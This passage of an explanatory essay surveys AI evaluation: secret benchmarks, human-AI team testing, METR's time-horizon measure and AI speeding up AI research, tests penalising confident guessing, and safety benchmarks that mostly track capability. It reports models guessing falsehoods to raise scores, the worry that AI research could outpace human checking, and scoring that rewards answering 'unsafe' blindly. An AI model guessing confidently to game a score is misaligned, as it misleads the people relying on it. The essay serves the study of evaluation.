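Benchmark makers have responded to training for the test by keeping more material secret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private tests in its index "to prevent gaming". Tests with secret questions or answers now account for 60% of the index. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions, but not from paying professionals to write similar ones. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find.

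### Testing AI alone or together with people

Most benchmarks of professional work give a task to a model alone and compare the result with what a person produced alone. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson criticised the goal of imitating what people do. He argued that if AI does what people already do, workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and influence pass to those who control the machines. Workers remain necessary and can claim a share of the gains if AI instead helps people do new things. He also thought that imitation limits progress, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure but no modern medicine.

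Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations" in "AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game" (2025), borrowing the chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team. *UpBench* (2025) summarises the idea as having people and AI solve tasks together, so that testers can measure how much AI adds to what people can do. The proposal includes hiring crowdworkers, keeping permanent leaderboards and running randomised trials to measure how much each change to the team improves its results.

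Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that current benchmarks mostly reward confident answers and seldom reward a model for asking a good question or helping someone learn. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI system more accurate could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people had trouble predicting what a more complex system would do. They also cite a study of creative work in which non-experts benefited when a model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either effect, or the slowdown in METR's trial with experienced programmers.

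Testing people and AI together is practical, at least on a small scale. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares how well people, models, and people working with models solve programming problems. Twelve of the 15 best performers said they had relied on AI strategically, and logs of their work show them reasoning with the model to find a better approach.

There is less evidence that testing models on their own causes employers to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on economic theory, in which incentives influence whether new technology replaces workers or assists them. Benchmarks are one such incentive, but employers' desire to spend less on wages is a much more direct one. They also cite figures from Anthropic on how people use its models. The share of tasks that an automatic classifier labels as assisting a person rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while most benchmarks still tested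 models on their own. These figures cover only one company's users, so they are weak evidence against the claim that such tests lead to replacement.

Workers and governments also need tests of AI alone to foresee its effects. Suppose a translator scores 70 on a test by herself and 90 with either of two models. Model A scores 60 by itself, and model B scores 88. The models rate equally on a joint test, but an employer might keep her if the firm uses model A, because she adds 30 points, and dismiss her if it uses model B, because she adds only 2. She could foresee this risk from the models' solo scores. But someone who looked only at those scores would rate model A far below model B, although both help her equally.

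Kulveit and colleagues would still use tests of AI alone for cheap initial screening, but would test early designs with simulated users and save tests with real people for systems close to release. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent the biases, tiredness and emotions of real ones.

### Choosing tests by possible harm

Economic value is a poor guide to which dangers need testing. A benchmark weighted by GDP or wages gives no weight to a model's ability to help someone build an illegal weapon, because there is no legal market for such help. The knowledge of chemistry that makes a model a good tutor can also make it dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that judging models by potential harm can reverse the usual ranking. GPT-5 may rank below the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design.

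Developers and evaluators tend to start with a harm and ask who could cause it, what currently stops them, and which of those obstacles a model might remove. They then look for a safe task that requires the same ability, and decide in advance which results would call for stronger safeguards. When the danger is misuse, they may need to include people in the test, since the risk depends on how much further someone gets with the model's help. Kulveit and colleagues note that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate this risk.

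Tidy test tasks are less of a problem for safety evaluators than for employers, who may wrongly conclude from a model's success that it can handle a messy office. Safety evaluators can use the same tasks to rule out a danger, because a model that fails even with clear instructions and all the necessary material will probably fail under harder conditions too. However, they have to give the model suitable software, since the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were partly due to a poor software harness. Once models start to pass, the test can no longer rule out the danger, and evaluators need a harder one.

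### METR's time horizon

METR tests AI on software tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2025) describes its aim as better predicting and measuring abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI. One concern is that AI could automate AI research, so that models improve faster than people can check them. Programming is valuable work, but it matters here because AI research depends on it. A benchmark weighted by employment would hardly reflect the automation of AI research, because so few people work in the field.

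METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time people need for a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A long horizon doesn't mean the model is reliable on tasks of that length. With a horizon of 27 hours and a β of 0.6, for example, a model would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 5.4 hours.

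Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

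Models did worse at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for estimating the risk because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running before anyone can write the code.

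The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

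Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

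Extrapolating from these tasks to real research is also uncertain. Naam found much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark scores implied. METR has looked for more direct evidence at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for them.

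Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the risk from AI accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company will reach it when overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold concerns the speed of research, not the price of a model's work. A high score on programming tasks can be a sign that a company is approaching the threshold, but can't show that the company has crossed it.

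### Models that guess

A highly capable model can still state falsehoods with confidence. Benchmarks often fail to detect this because they count only correct answers. A wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know", so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises guessing. The original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models cannot search for the answers, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test's "hallucination rate" is

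wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered)

so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, published these rates in autumn 2026:

| Model | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
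| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The 59% rate leaves out every question GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Argon answered fewer correctly (48%), but only about 2% of its responses were wrong.

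Whether the extra knowledge is worth the extra errors depends on the user. The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which favours Carbon by 54 to 46. If a wrong answer cost as much as ten correct ones were worth, Argon would win. In general, when a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *k*, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

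k / (1 + k)

The test's main score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. For a lawyer who loses nine times as much from a false citation as she gains from a correct one, that threshold is 90%.

A high score for general capability does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Intelligence Index but guessed far more often than either Gemini model. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that overall scores did not reliably predict hallucination rates. They chose their test's topics partly for economic importance, from fields that account for 44% of US wages. Economic relevance can therefore guide the choice of topics even in a test meant to measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

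The hallucination rate also has to appear alongside a measure of knowledge, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Its main score would be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The rate does not directly measure honesty either, because a model may be wrong after learning something false. A test for lying needs evidence that the model asserts something its other answers contradict.

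Developers have some incentive to reduce guessing, because the hallucination rate makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed as rarely as Argon and its other results stayed the same, it would gain 2.75 points (0.05 × 55). The leading models are often only one or two points apart. Artificial Analysis attributed part of Argon's improvement on the index over Google's earlier models to fewer hallucinations.

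### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

A test presented as a measure of safety can also mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many safety benchmarks for this problem. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

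Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. MT-Bench, a set of conversations that researchers used to test alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between ordinary capability benchmarks. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its MT-Bench score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

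A safety test can be accurate even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models cause fewer accidents, their scores should be better. But that improvement would have come with ordinary progress, so the scores aren't evidence that safety work achieved anything extra. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

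More recent research has found that the relationship between capability and safety differs by the kind of safety tested. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay safe during long tasks on a computer, more capable models were generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models use dangerous abilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

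Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents and found faults in the scoring as well. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

2π / (1 + π)

on the main measure. With 52.7% of the records unsafe, that is 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. A developer who trained for this score could get a respectable result from a model that never recognises safe behaviour.

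On AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, the safety score falls as the agent completes more of a harmful task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models in the main comparison, at 0.89. The score does not show whether it refused the tasks or was too weak to carry them out. If weakness was the reason, training the model to be a better office assistant could make it more dangerous, even if it became no more likely to attempt harmful tasks.
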